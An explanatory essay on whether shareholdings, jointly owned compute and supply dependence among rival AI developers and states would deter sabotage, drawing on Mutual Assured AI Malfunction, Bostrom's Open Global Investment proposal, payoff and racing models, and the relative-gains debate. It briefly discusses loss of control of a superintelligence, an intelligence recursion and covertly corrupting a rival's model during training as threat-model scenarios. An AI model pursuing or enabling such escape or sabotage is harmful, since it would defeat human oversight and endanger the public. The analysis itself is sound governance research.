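# Economic interdependence and cross-ownership among AI rivals as a deterrent to sabotage

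## The proposal and the sabotage it is meant to prevent

Two parties are economically interdependent when each relies on the other for part of its income or supplies, whether through trade, lending or ownership of one another's businesses. Scholars of international relations have long debated the commercial peace, the theory that trade and investment between countries make war less likely. In 2025 a version of this theory entered the debate over advanced artificial intelligence. The claim is that states and companies competing to build the most capable AI would be less likely to attack one another's projects if each stood to lose something when the other's project failed.

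In this debate, sabotage means any deliberate act, open or covert, that damages, delays or corrupts the models, data centres, chips, power or staff of a rival's AI project. A stake is anything of value that an actor loses if the rival's project fails, such as shares in the rival, a half-interest in a data centre, or sales to a rival that buys a large part of what the actor sells.

### Why a rival might attack

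The leading AI companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems at least as capable as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. Superintelligence is the stage beyond AGI, when AI is far better than people at nearly all of that work. Discussions of sabotage start from the fear of what happens to everyone else if one actor reaches superintelligence alone.

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the reasoning that encourages a race to AGI, though they argue against racing. On this reasoning, AGI would let its owner automate most or all labour. Large groups of such systems would speed up research and economic growth, and a big enough economic and technological lead would become a military one. This could end in a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead that allows its holder to dominate the world. Dung and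 Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first to build AGI would necessarily get that far. Even if they are right, a government that believes a rival is about to reach such a position has a reason to strike first, and a stronger one if the rival cannot bind itself in advance not to use the advantage.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that American promises of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. They expect the sole owner of a superintelligence to develop and deploy new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, perhaps undermining nuclear deterrence. Critics have replied that such a large lead is hard to imagine because the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the lead could come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves at machine speed. A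 country that reached this point a few months early might pull far ahead in that time.

Another motive for sabotage is the fear that developers might lose control of a superintelligence, which would harm their allies as well as their enemies. This motive is a problem for any scheme built on ownership, because a share in a project pays nothing if its owners lose control of it. A government that fears this outcome more than a rival's victory gives up little by wrecking a project in which it has invested.

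Governments have sabotaged one another's strategic technology before. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, list the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyber operations against North Korea's. The Iranian and North Korean cases took place without a declared war. But all three targets were state weapons programmes, whereas private companies do most of the leading work in AI. Barnett and Scher leave open whether there is a precedent for nations sabotaging private firms.

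AI projects also make good targets. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. They describe security at most laboratories in 2025 as lax, and judge that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a theory of deterrence on these premises. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that any great power would disable a rival's AI project if the rival moved towards a "strategic monopoly" on superintelligence or towards losing control of a superintelligence. Since each side can foresee this, each has a reason not to make an aggressive bid for dominance. They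 call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

The threatened attacks escalate in stages. Covert interference, such as corrupting a model while it trains, is near the low end. Open cyberattacks on the project come next, followed as a last resort by physical strikes on data centres or the plants that supply them. After that, a wider war becomes possible. A state that escalates one stage at a time shows its growing alarm and gives the rival a chance to stop.

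The nuclear comparison is misleading about what triggers a response. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens sabotage in response to a rival's progress, before any attack. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that MAIM does not depend on attribution, which means identifying an attacker with enough confidence to punish them. A developer who expects somebody to ruin its training run has a reason for caution even if it would never learn who did it.

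MAIM is partly a forecast and partly a set of recommendations. The forecast is that states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone plans for it. The recommendations are meant to make those threats less dangerous. States would agree on which activities would provoke an attack (fully automated recursion is the main candidate), let each other inspect their facilities, and avoid fortifying data centres in ways that look like preparation for a breakout. Whether the resulting balance would hold is disputed. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three claims and examines the grounds for each.

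### Open Global Investment

MAIM leaves the motive for sabotage in place and tries to use it for deterrence. The opposite approach is to weaken the motive by giving rivals a stake in one another's success. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) states this approach most clearly in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, which proposes that one or more ordinary corporations build AGI under rules set by a host government and open their shares to buyers worldwide.

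His worked example is a single American company, which he calls AGI Corp. Private individuals, sovereign wealth funds and foreign governments all buy shares, and the company encourages major powers that Washington regards as strategic rivals to do the same, "perhaps up to some high limit, such as 20% for any single country." Profit can be separated from control by issuing different classes of shares. Anyone can buy ordinary shares, which carry one vote each, while the company can reserve shares with 10 or 1,000 votes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. A rival outside that framework would therefore hold something close to a passive stake, which pays profits but brings no votes, board seat or access to information.

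Bostrom gives three reasons for the model. It would rest on property law, which courts and investors have tested for centuries, whereas a new international body would have to build trust from scratch. It would spread ownership among powerful people and states, who would then want to defend the arrangement. It could also happen in practice, since incumbents would have to give up little. In the preamble to a later version, Bostrom describes the model as "basically the status quo" and says he does not put it forward with a very high level of conviction.

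Bostrom discusses sabotage under the second of these motives. Responding to people who want the American government to take over AGI development, he objects that a national project would shut out foreign powers. Under his model, they could invest in a project based abroad, which would give them less reason to race against it regardless of the consequences or to turn to "desperate acts of sabotage." In an appendix, he adds that rivals would first need to be reasonably confident that the host would respect their holdings, and he suggests legal and technical protections to give them that confidence.

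Bostrom writes little else about sabotage itself. He cites a formal model of AI racing that he published in 2016 with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, but otherwise the effect is a conjecture. *Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025), a short summary of the proposal and its critics, includes a table that rates the proposal as reducing international conflict and a nationalised project as increasing it. The ratings are Bostrom's opinion where he gave one and Algon's judgement elsewhere, so they add no independent support.

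Bostrom writes that rivals might pursue their own AGI projects even if they were heavily invested in the American one and trusted Washington to honour its commitments, because they would still fear that the United States might one day restrict their access to the technology. A share in the profits is at present "certainly not enough" to make them stop, he says, though it might slightly reduce the urgency or scale of their efforts. He can imagine it persuading them to stop only in special circumstances, for example if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing carried an extreme risk of catastrophe for everyone. His main defence is that a national project, or a company closed to outsiders, would give rivals even stronger reasons to race.

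The concession complicates the incentive that the shares create. If China bought a fifth of AGI Corp and closed its own laboratories, it would simply want the American project to succeed. But if it keeps its laboratories running, sabotage would lose it money on the shares while giving those laboratories more time to catch up.

A second difficulty is that shares in one American company might restrain foreign governments from attacking the United States, but would not restrain the United States from attacking anyone else. In the single-company version, Bostrom even lists restricting rivals' access to advanced chips as one way friendly governments could help AGI Corp keep a big lead. He notes that the model is geographically neutral and that several countries could each host a company. Two-way restraint would need an arrangement like this, with Americans owning a substantial part of a Chinese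 project. Algon reports the objection that the Chinese government limits foreign investment and exerts a good deal of control over domestic companies.

The two approaches also partly conflict. MAIM needs a credible threat of sabotage to deter states from seeking dominance, whereas cross-ownership is meant to make states reluctant to carry out that threat. A stake that fully deterred sabotage would protect reckless projects as well as careful ones. Advocates of cross-ownership can reply that a bid for dominance would alarm rivals less if they shared in the proceeds, but that argument depends on how much a frightened government would value its share.

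### Kinds of tie and kinds of rival

Cross-ownership, in which rivals or investors from rival countries own shares in each other's companies, is the easiest way to tie rivals together. A weak form of it already exists. Bostrom observed in June 2025 that anyone could buy shares in Alphabet, Meta or the main designer of AI chips, and could invest indirectly in some private laboratories through listed companies that had stakes in them. He also points out that an investor who cannot tell which company will win can hold shares in all the plausible contenders. That investor would lose money if any one of them were damaged, but might recover part of the loss if a competitor gained.

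Rivals could also tie themselves together physically by sharing compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems. They could own a facility jointly or place part of their capacity on each other's territory. Bostrom suggests spreading AGI Corp's data centres over several countries to guard against the American government seizing the company. With some assets abroad, the government could not take everything, and the host countries could seize those assets in return if Washington broke its word. The same arrangement might discourage a host country from attacking a project that runs partly on its own soil, though the host could just as well shut down its portion and attack the rest.

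Rivals may also depend on each other's supplies. One country designs the chips, another makes the machines that print them, and a third refines the minerals that go into both. A supply that one country controls and others cannot quickly replace is a chokepoint. If each side controls a chokepoint that the other needs, they are in a mutual hostage situation, because each could destroy or withhold something the other values. Unlike a shareholding, this dependence usually arises without anyone intending it as a restraint. It also works equally well as a weapon, as in Hendrycks and Khoja's remark about blocking chip supplies for months or years.

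The word "rivals" covers both firms and states, which have different aims and face different legal risks. A company that sabotaged a competitor would commit a crime in its own country and expose its managers to prison. If it owned a large enough share of that competitor, sabotage would also hurt its own profits. A state can order sabotage through its intelligence services with little fear of any court, and it may care more about security than about dividends. Barnett and Scher accordingly treat benefit sharing between companies separately from benefit sharing between countries. They list the first as one way to weaken a winner-takes-all race, and the second as one thing that might help governments move from mutual threats to an agreement.

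The owner of the stake is also not always the one who decides to attack. A Chinese pension fund or billionaire might own shares in an American laboratory while a security ministry in Beijing plans an operation against it. The loss would then fall on people who may not hear of the plan until it is over.

### How a tie could hold back an attacker

Cross-ownership deters sabotage most directly by making the attacker share the loss. If a government's sovereign wealth fund owns part of a rival's AI company, destroying the company's data centres destroys some of the fund's wealth. This restraint only requires the government to take that loss into account and to expect that it would otherwise have received the money. It doesn't require goodwill or knowledge of the rival's intentions.

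A tie can also deter sabotage through domestic groups that would lose from an attack and have influence with the government. Bostrom relies most on this channel, arguing that if political and economic elites invest their own money in the AI corporation, influential people at home and abroad will oppose hostile action against it. He models this on an old practice of multinational companies. When they build expensive infrastructure in a country with weak courts, they bring in prominent local families as co-investors, so that the government would have to harm its own friends to seize the infrastructure. Expropriation happens in public, so the families have time to object, but sabotage is often secret and may not give investors that chance.

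A final possibility is that a stake restrains sabotage by revealing intentions. Anyone can promise not to attack, so a promise alone is weak evidence. A government planning an attack would be reluctant to give its rival something valuable that the rival could keep or destroy, and a steady sale of such holdings might serve as a warning. Bostrom does not discuss this mechanism, but it is the one most relevant to the distrust behind MAIM, which arises because a leading state cannot make its assurances believable. A lagging state that buys shares in the leader's company gives some evidence that it does not intend to attack, but it learns much less about what the leader will do with a superintelligence. To ease that fear, the leader would have to give up something itself, for example by granting voting rights that it cannot easily cancel or placing data centres within the other side's reach.

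## How a stake in a rival changes the payoff from sabotage

Shares in a rival's AI project deter an attacker only if the loss on them plus the other costs of an attack exceeds the expected gain. A small model, which uses hypothetical numbers and does not come from the published literature, illustrates how large a holding that takes.

### A model of the decision to attack

State A is deciding whether to sabotage an AI project in state B. The model measures security and money in the same unit, such as billions of dollars.

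| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| W | What B's success is worth to the project's owners | 100 |
| L | What B's success costs A | 30 |
| Δp | How far sabotage lowers B's chance of success | 0.4 |
| s | The share of B's project that A owns | varies |
| h | Honour probability: the chance that A's shares still pay out when it matters | varies |
| c | The cost of the attack, including any assets of A's that it destroys along with the target | 1 |
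| a | The chance that B attributes the attack to A | 0.3 |
| R + T | Retaliation by B, plus the trade that A loses | 20 |

If A does nothing, B succeeds with some probability p. That success costs A the amount L, but A also collects its share of the proceeds, which is worth s·h·W on average. If A attacks, B's chance of success falls to p − Δp. A then pays c for certain, and R + T if B works out who was responsible. Subtracting one expected payoff from the other gives the condition under which A attacks:

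**Δp(L − s·h·W) > c + a(R + T)**

The left side is A's gain from making B less likely to succeed, minus A's loss on its shares in B. The right side is the expected cost of the operation. The original probability p cancels out, so A needs to know how much an attack would lower B's chance of success, but not what that chance was.

With no shares, A expects to gain 0.4 × 30 = 12 from the attack and lose 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7, so it attacks. To stop it, the shares must reduce that gain to 7, which happens when s·h reaches 12.5%. If A thinks there is an even chance that B's government will honour its shares (h = 50%), it must own 25% of the project (s = 25%). At h = 10%, it would have to own 125%, which is impossible. Under the 20% limit per country that Bostrom suggests as an example, A would need to put h at 62.5% or higher.

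The value of h matters so much because a government is not deterred by losing shares it already expects to lose. If A expects B to confiscate its shares in any serious crisis, destroying the project costs A nothing extra. The same applies if A can quietly sell the shares before it attacks.

The result is also sensitive to L, which is the hardest number to estimate because it includes A's fear of what B would do with a superintelligence. If L is 60 instead of 30, the stake A needs rises from 12.5% to 42.5%, even with h at 100%. L would also be higher if A kept its own AI laboratories open, because B's success would then end A's chance of winning.

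Deterring a more effective attack also takes a larger stake. If sabotage cut B's chance of success by 0.8 at the same cost, s·h would have to reach about 21%. If sabotage cut the chance by only 0.2, A would not attack even without shares, because the gain of 6 would be less than the cost of 7.

The model assumes that A is a single decision-maker that counts every loss in full. When private investors own the shares and a security ministry plans the attack, s should be the holding multiplied by the weight the ministry gives investors' losses. If the ministry gives those losses a fifth of the weight it gives the state's own, a 25% private holding deters it only as much as a 5% state holding would.

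### Losses that do not depend on being caught

A loses trade only if B identifies it as the attacker and responds, so the model multiplies T by a. But the damage itself lowers the value of A's shares in B, even if nobody ever learns who was responsible.

In the example, an effective stake of 12.5% adds 5 to A's expected loss from the attack. Extra trade would have the same effect only if A had about 17 more at risk, because A would lose that trade only if the attack were attributed to it, and the chance of that is three in ten. If the chance were one in twenty, A would need to have 100 more at risk. Shares are therefore most useful where attribution is hard, as it often is with cyberattacks. If B could identify an attacker at least 55% of the time, the threat of retaliation and lost trade would deter A in this example without any shares.

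Jointly owned facilities deter sabotage by raising c. If A keeps chips worth 5 in the data centre it wants to destroy, c rises from 1 to 6 and the attack is no longer worthwhile. As with shares, A bears the loss whether or not B identifies the attacker. But the chips deter only attacks that would damage them. Corrupting B's model during training would reduce the value of A's shares but leave the chips intact.

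### The version for firms

Suppose company A could sabotage company B, raising its own profit by G and lowering B's by D. If A owns a share s of B, it loses s × D on that holding, so the attack is profitable only if G is greater than s × D. If G is 10 and D is 40, a 25% stake is enough to remove the profit. The cost of the operation and the risk of prosecution make a smaller stake sufficient.

Economists apply the same reasoning to ordinary competition. A company that cuts its price takes customers from its rivals, and if it owns part of a rival, it bears part of that rival's loss. Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, analyze such cases by analogy with mergers between competitors. They separate financial interest, the right to a share of profits, from corporate control, the power to make a company's decisions. A's incentive to sabotage a rival depends on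 its financial interest in that rival, so a passive stake restrains A as much as a voting stake of the same size.

Under the condition for firms, shares do little if there are only two companies and every sale that B loses goes to A. G then equals D, and A would have to own all of B before the shares alone removed the gain. Partial ownership can remove the gain because B usually loses more from sabotage than A gains. With more competitors, A captures less of B's lost profit. If that profit were split equally among five remaining companies, including A, then A would receive a fifth of it, and a 20% stake in B would be enough.

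These calculations are most reliable when A itself owns the shares, because the loss appears in its own accounts. They are less reliable when the same outside investors own shares in both companies, because they then depend on A's managers caring about their shareholders' other investments. O'Brien (2019), in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, describes knowledge of how ownership translates into control as unsettled.

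A stake can also discourage legitimate competition. *Silent Interests and All-Pay Auctions* analyses contests in which every company pays its bid but only the highest bidder wins the prize. Research races are similar, since the losers do not recover their spending. If the strongest company owns a large passive share of the second strongest, it may decide not to compete. Both companies may then make more profit, but the prize may go to the less capable one. If the weaker company owns shares in the stronger one, both companies' profits are also likely to rise, but without this loss of efficiency. On this analysis, a lagging AI developer buying into the leader causes less distortion than the leader buying into the laggard.

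### Evidence from contests

Economists have studied sabotage most closely among employees competing for promotion. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, argued that when pay depends on how workers compare with each other, narrowing pay differences reduces uncooperative behaviour. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015) survey later research in *Sabotage in Contests*. In their basic model, a contestant's payoff is the loser's prize, plus the probability of winning multiplied by the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes, minus the cost of effort and sabotage. A contestant increases sabotage until the last unit costs as much as it adds in expected prize money, so a smaller gap leads to less sabotage.

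Owning shares in a rival narrows the gap between the payoffs from winning and losing. If projects A and B compete for a prize of 100 and the loser gets nothing, the gap is 100. If A's owners buy 25% of B, they get 100 when A wins and 25 when B wins, so their gap falls to 75. If the two groups of owners instead exchange a quarter of their shares, each gets 75 for a win and 25 for a loss, so the gap falls to 50. An exchange has a stronger effect because each side gives up part of its own prize as well as gaining part of its rival's.

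Experiments support the link between prizes and sabotage. In the laboratory tournaments of *Sabotage in Tournaments*, participants put in more effort and sabotaged each other more when the difference in wages was larger. Chowdhury and Gürtler also report that when Spanish football raised the reward for a win from two league points to three, teams fielded more attackers and more defenders, and committed more fouls. Evidence from judo suggests that lighter punishment also encourages sabotage. Defensive acts that drew a penalty became more common after a 2009 rule change let competitors commit one without punishment.

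These cases are very different from rivalry between governments, and Chowdhury and Gürtler note that there is almost no field evidence outside sport. In one experiment they review, participants on a fixed wage still sabotaged each other when they could see how they ranked, although a better rank earned them no more money. If governments care about rank in the same way, sharing the financial gains will not remove the motive for sabotage.

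The survey also suggests where a stake would matter most. In contests with three or more players, the strongest usually attracts the most sabotage because it most threatens the others. An attack on one player helps all its rivals, so each has a reason to let another carry it out, and in theory sabotage declines as the number of contestants grows. That protection disappears when one attack hurts every opponent at once. In an experiment where sabotage worked this way, the number of contestants did not affect how much sabotage occurred. Among AI developers, an attack on a chip supplier that all of a saboteur's rivals use would work the same way.

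### Enmity and the race to be first

The gap between winning and losing also affects how carefully developers work. The racing model that Bostrom cites first appeared in a technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), *Racing to the Precipice*. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so cutting corners improves a team's chance of winning. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.

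A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 1 − e if a rival's does, where e is the team's "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model does not cover teams that would prefer disaster to a rival's victory.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(e·n), or complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. Taking slightly less care raises a team's chance of winning by an amount that depends on μ, and the benefit of winning grows with e. But less care also makes disaster more likely if the team wins, and the formula gives the level at which these effects balance. With two teams and μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 when e = 1, and the risk of disaster is 50%. At e = 0.75, the risk is 33%. With five teams and the same μ, the risk is 80% at e = 1 and 60% at e =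 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. They do not discuss shareholdings, but we can use their formula to estimate the effect of one. Suppose the owners of two projects exchange a quarter of their shares, and both groups expect the shares to pay out. Winning is now worth 0.75 to each group and losing is worth 0.25. If we rescale these values so that winning is worth 1, losing is worth a third, and enmity (e) is 2/3. The risk of disaster falls from 50% to 25%. If each group expects only a 50% chance that the shares will pay out, the risk is about 42%, and if it expects a 10% chance, about 49%.

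The exchange also makes sabotage less attractive. Without it, each team in the two-team race has an expected payoff of 0.25, since it wins half the time and half of all wins end in disaster. If it disabled its rival, it could proceed with complete safety and get 1, a gain of 0.75 before costs. After the exchange, the race is worth 0.375 to each group of owners and disabling the rival is worth 0.75, so the gain is half as large. Part of this reduction comes from the race being safer, which gives each side more to lose by ending it.

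Information weakens these effects. If teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's, the risk in the two-team example starts at 67% instead of 50%. The same share exchange lowers it to 60% when each team knows only its own capability and to 52% when all capabilities are public. This gives some support to passive stakes, which do not entitle their holders to inside information. Chowdhury and Gürtler reach a similar conclusion about sabotage. Contestants who cannot see who is ahead cannot single out the leader, and experiments found that hiding interim results increased early effort. However, secrecy also makes retaliation harder, because retaliating requires knowing who carried out an attack.

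In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) present a newer model in which two states each choose whether to race or pause. If the winner raced, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the harm from a catastrophe can exceed the benefit of a safe victory. The model replaces enmity with a "winner's advantage" between 0 and 1, which covers hostility, the benefits that spill over to the loser and how quickly victory becomes military power. When this advantage is smaller, both states will accept a pause at a lower estimate of how bad a catastrophe would be. Shares in a rival could reduce the financial part of the advantage but would do little about the military part.

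### Whether shareholders would favour speed

One objection is that shares reward success however a company achieves it. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested but do not have to pay for harm beyond that. Suppose a project can move fast, with a 60% chance of a success worth 100 and a 10% chance of a disaster that does 500 of harm, or slowly, with a 45% chance of the same success and no risk of disaster. An investor with 25% of the shares expects 15 from the fast option and 11.25 from the slow one, but the fast option is worth 10 to the world and the slow one 45. Issuing new shares also brings in money that a company can spend on more compute.

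Part of the answer is that a state could be a victim as well as an investor. If a fifth of the harm fell on its own people, the fast option would be worth only 5 to it, and it would prefer the slow one. A fund manager with no responsibility for those people would still prefer the fast one. The holder of a passive stake also can't vote for speed, though it might still lobby against safety rules that would reduce its dividends.

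The racing model supports a stronger reply. A disaster in that model is worth 0 to the owners, which is what a limited-liability share pays when a company collapses. The fall in risk from 50% to 25% therefore occurs even though shareholders ignore any harm beyond their investment. Sharing the prize makes each side less desperate to win, which is enough to halve the risk in this model. The remaining 25% may be far more than the public would accept, and the benefit depends on both sides holding shares in each other. If only one rival buys shares in the other, the company that sells them has no new reason to slow down.

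### Whether a stake would protect reckless projects

The threat of sabotage may be useful when a rival's project is dangerous, and owning a stake in the rival makes that threat less believable. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, provide some theoretical support for such threats. They simulate developers who copy successful strategies in a race where ignoring safety makes a developer faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. If careless developers are one and a half times as fast and the prize is large, carelessness spreads whenever the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%, although everyone would do better by being careful.

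Han and colleagues then let careful developers slow down careless ones by giving up some of their own speed. When the penalty is severe enough to halt both sides, careful behaviour wins throughout that range. But in the model, only careful developers can punish, and only for carelessness. Han and colleagues acknowledge that real developers might attack competitors simply to get ahead. They also find that punishment can hold back useful innovation, while rewarding careful developers avoids that problem. An ordinary share is a poor substitute for such a reward because it pays the same whether a developer succeeds through care or luck.

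The payoff model suggests that a stake would weaken the threat of sabotage without removing it. Suppose A's effective stake is 20%, so an attack would gain it 4 but cost it 7, and A holds back. Now suppose B's project becomes careless, and an attack would also cut the chance of a disaster by 10 percentage points. If the disaster would cost A 100, preventing it adds 10 to A's gain, and A attacks. A's shares do not reduce this added gain, because a disaster would make them worthless. Even without the risk of disaster, A would attack if B's bid for dominance convinced it that losing would cost 40 instead of 30, because its gain would then rise to 8.

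This reply works only if A can tell a reckless project from a careful one, and a passive shareholder has no right to the information that would help it do so. B might also misjudge A's limit. If B took A's investment as a promise not to attack, it might continue past the point at which A was still prepared to attack.

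## Why a share of the profits may not matter: relative gains

In the payoff model, L is A's total loss if B succeeds. Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about how large L would be if B's success also made A richer. Their debate is about relative gains, which are what one side gains compared with its rival, as opposed to absolute gains, which compare a state only with its own earlier position.

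### The realist objection

Realists hold that states must provide their own security because there is no world government to do it for them. The Open University's *China and the USA* quotes Kenneth Waltz, who wrote in 1979 that two states will not cooperate, even when both would gain greatly, "so long as each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities."

Joseph Grieco defended this view in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He was responding to scholars who accepted that the absence of a world government makes cooperation harder, but thought that international institutions could help states cooperate. Grieco argued that they had misunderstood how that absence affects states. Elsewhere, he described states as "acutely sensitive to any erosion of their relative capabilities." On this view, a state may refuse a profitable deal even if it is sure that its partner will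 keep its word. The objection would therefore still apply if the honour probability h were 100%.

The Open University also describes a fear of dependence. If one side relies on the other much more than the other relies on it, the less dependent side can threaten to exploit that. China and the United States both have this worry about their access to oil. A government that relied on dividends from a rival's AI company would have a similar worry.

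### Richer and weaker

Suppose countries A and B each have an income of 100, and B hosts an AI venture that adds 500. If A owns a minority share of the venture, it can gain a lot of money and still fall behind B.

| Outcome | A's income | B's income | A's income relative to B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No venture, or A sabotages it | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Venture succeeds, A owns nothing | 100 | 600 | 17% |
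| Venture succeeds, A owns 20% and B owns the rest | 200 | 500 | 40% |
| Venture succeeds, A owns 20%, other countries own 40% and B owns 40% | 200 | 300 | 67% |

With a 20% share, A's income doubles while B's grows fivefold. If both countries spend 3% of their income on their armed forces, A's military budget rises from 3 to 6 and B's from 3 to 15. A's government would protect the venture if it cared only about income, but would sabotage it to restore parity if it cared only about the military balance.

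Most governments presumably care about both absolute and relative gains. Suppose A values the venture at its own gain minus a fraction r of B's. With the 20% share, A gains 100 and B gains 400, so A wants the venture to succeed only if r is below a quarter. More generally, if A and B own the whole venture between them, A's share has to exceed r/(1 + r), which is a third when r is 0.5 and a half when r is 1.

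A keeps its position relative to B only if its share of the profits equals its share of the two countries' combined starting income. Two countries with equal incomes would have to split the profits evenly. The 20% limit in Bostrom's example would preserve the position of a country with a quarter of the host's income, but a country with an income closer to the host's would need a larger share.

The last row of the table is more favourable to his proposal. When other countries also own shares, the host keeps less of the gain, and A's relative loss shrinks even though its dividends are the same. Giving A alone about 36% of the venture would also raise A's income to 67% of B's and would cost the host less, but it would exceed the 20% limit. However, the table leaves out that the host can tax the venture before it pays dividends and can use the technology itself.

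### Whether more players weaken the concern

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states, but argued that they matter much less when more states are involved. If there are only two states and each cares only about its lead over the other, one's gain is the other's loss, so they cannot both gain from cooperating.

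Adding a third state can remove the relative loss from an unequal deal. Suppose a deal would give A 10 and B 20. With only two states, A falls 10 behind. If there is also a state C, which gains nothing, A's rivals gain 10 on average and A keeps pace with them. With five states, that average is 5 and A moves ahead of it. Refusing the deal can also leave A further behind. In the three-state case, if B makes the same deal with C instead, A gains nothing while its rivals gain 15 on average.

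These calculations treat all rivals as equally important, which is doubtful for advanced AI. If A gives B's gain 80% of the weight and C's only 20%, the deal again leaves A behind, by 6. Snidal acknowledged that relative gains may still affect who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate. His argument applies better to companies. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) counts at least four American companies that were at the frontier of AI development before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its r1 model. A company that invested in one of several competitors could lose ground to that one and still gain on the others.

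In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco objected that Snidal had avoided the realist argument through his choice of assumptions. Snidal answered with a further proof that the effect of relative gains falls as the number of states rises. He said this proof did not depend on the disputed assumptions.

### When force is cheap

In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Robert Powell (1991) used a simple game-theoretic model to trace states' concern for relative gains to the constraints they face. Realists had assumed that states want relative gains, and their opponents that states want absolute gains. Powell thought this dispute was about the wrong thing, and neither side could prove its assumption about preferences by pointing to behaviour.

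*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post, explains the idea by analogy with economics. Economists assume that a company seeks as much profit as possible whether it is a monopolist or has many competitors, and they attribute differences in its behaviour to the market rather than to a change in its goals.

For states, the equivalent of the market is how much they would lose by using force. Suppose the AI venture earns A 100 but makes B strong enough to take 150 from A by war. If B would lose 200 in the fighting, it will not start a war, and A can enjoy its 100 without worrying about the gap. If B would lose only 50, it will attack, and A will end up 50 worse off than without the venture. A has the same goals in both cases, but it has a reason to stop the venture only when B would gain more from a war than it would lose.

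Grieco called Powell's model constructive but said that it left out other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. The fear of dependence may be one, since a government can use economic pressure without starting a war. Powell's approach is still useful because it identifies the conditions under which a share of the profits could deter sabotage. War between the United States and China would be extremely destructive while each can retaliate with nuclear weapons, so dividends could matter. They would no longer matter if a superintelligence undermined nuclear deterrence, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear it might.

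### If the first advanced system is decisive

B's success would harm A much more if it gave B a decisive strategic advantage. B could then also cancel A's dividends, since A could no longer retaliate. A's shares would therefore be most likely to become worthless in the outcome that A feared most.

Even a small chance of this outcome greatly raises the stake needed to deter A. In the earlier payoff example, A needed a 12.5% stake if it was certain that the shares would pay. Suppose A now thinks there is a 10% chance that B's success would be decisive, in which case A would lose 300 instead of 30 and the shares would pay nothing. With everything else unchanged, the stake A needs rises to about 44%. A 20% stake would deter A only if A put the chance of a decisive outcome below about 2.6%. These thresholds depend on the invented figure of 300, but a government that feared for its survival might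 estimate a larger loss.

A decisive advantage also removes the usual reason for rivals to cooperate, which is that they expect to meet again. The blog post illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does. Each player loses 1 per round if both cooperate and 5 if both cheat, so over three rounds each loses 3 if both always cooperate and 15 if both always cheat. But according to the post, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma if one side can eliminate the other, because there may be no second round.

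Gradual gains would make shares more useful. Suppose B's venture added 50 a year for ten years instead of 500 at once. A would receive 10 in the first year, before B had pulled far ahead, and could spend it on defence or on its own AI projects. If B stopped paying in the third year, A would still be strong enough to respond. Each side would have many chances to adjust the terms, whereas if B's power jumped suddenly, A's only chance to act would be before the jump.

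### Bostrom's reply

Bostrom accepts much of the objection. He expects a large enough gap in economic development to become a gap in military power too, and he notes that advanced AI could help directly with planning, logistics, drones and weapons research. The host might therefore refuse to sell the best systems abroad, so Bostrom claims only that shares might slow rivals' own projects "at the margins."

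He does give shareholders something besides money, since a rival with voting shares would have some say in how the company develops the technology and which products it sells. This answers the realist objection better than a dividend does, because a shareholder could vote to make the strongest systems available to its own country. But the host government could still block the sale, and a passive stake carries no vote.

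Bostrom also considers a future in which AI creates almost unlimited wealth. Someone with ten solar systems instead of a thousand galaxies would still have enough for nearly every purpose, so the size of a shareholding might hardly matter. He gives two reasons why this prospect may not calm anyone. Many people and states want to rank above others, and no amount of wealth can let all of them do so. Such abundance may also seem too unreal to reassure a government during the race, whereas it can see its shares rise in price. Rising share prices could discourage "desperate moves" by making the gains seem more real, but they would not prevent the change in rank.

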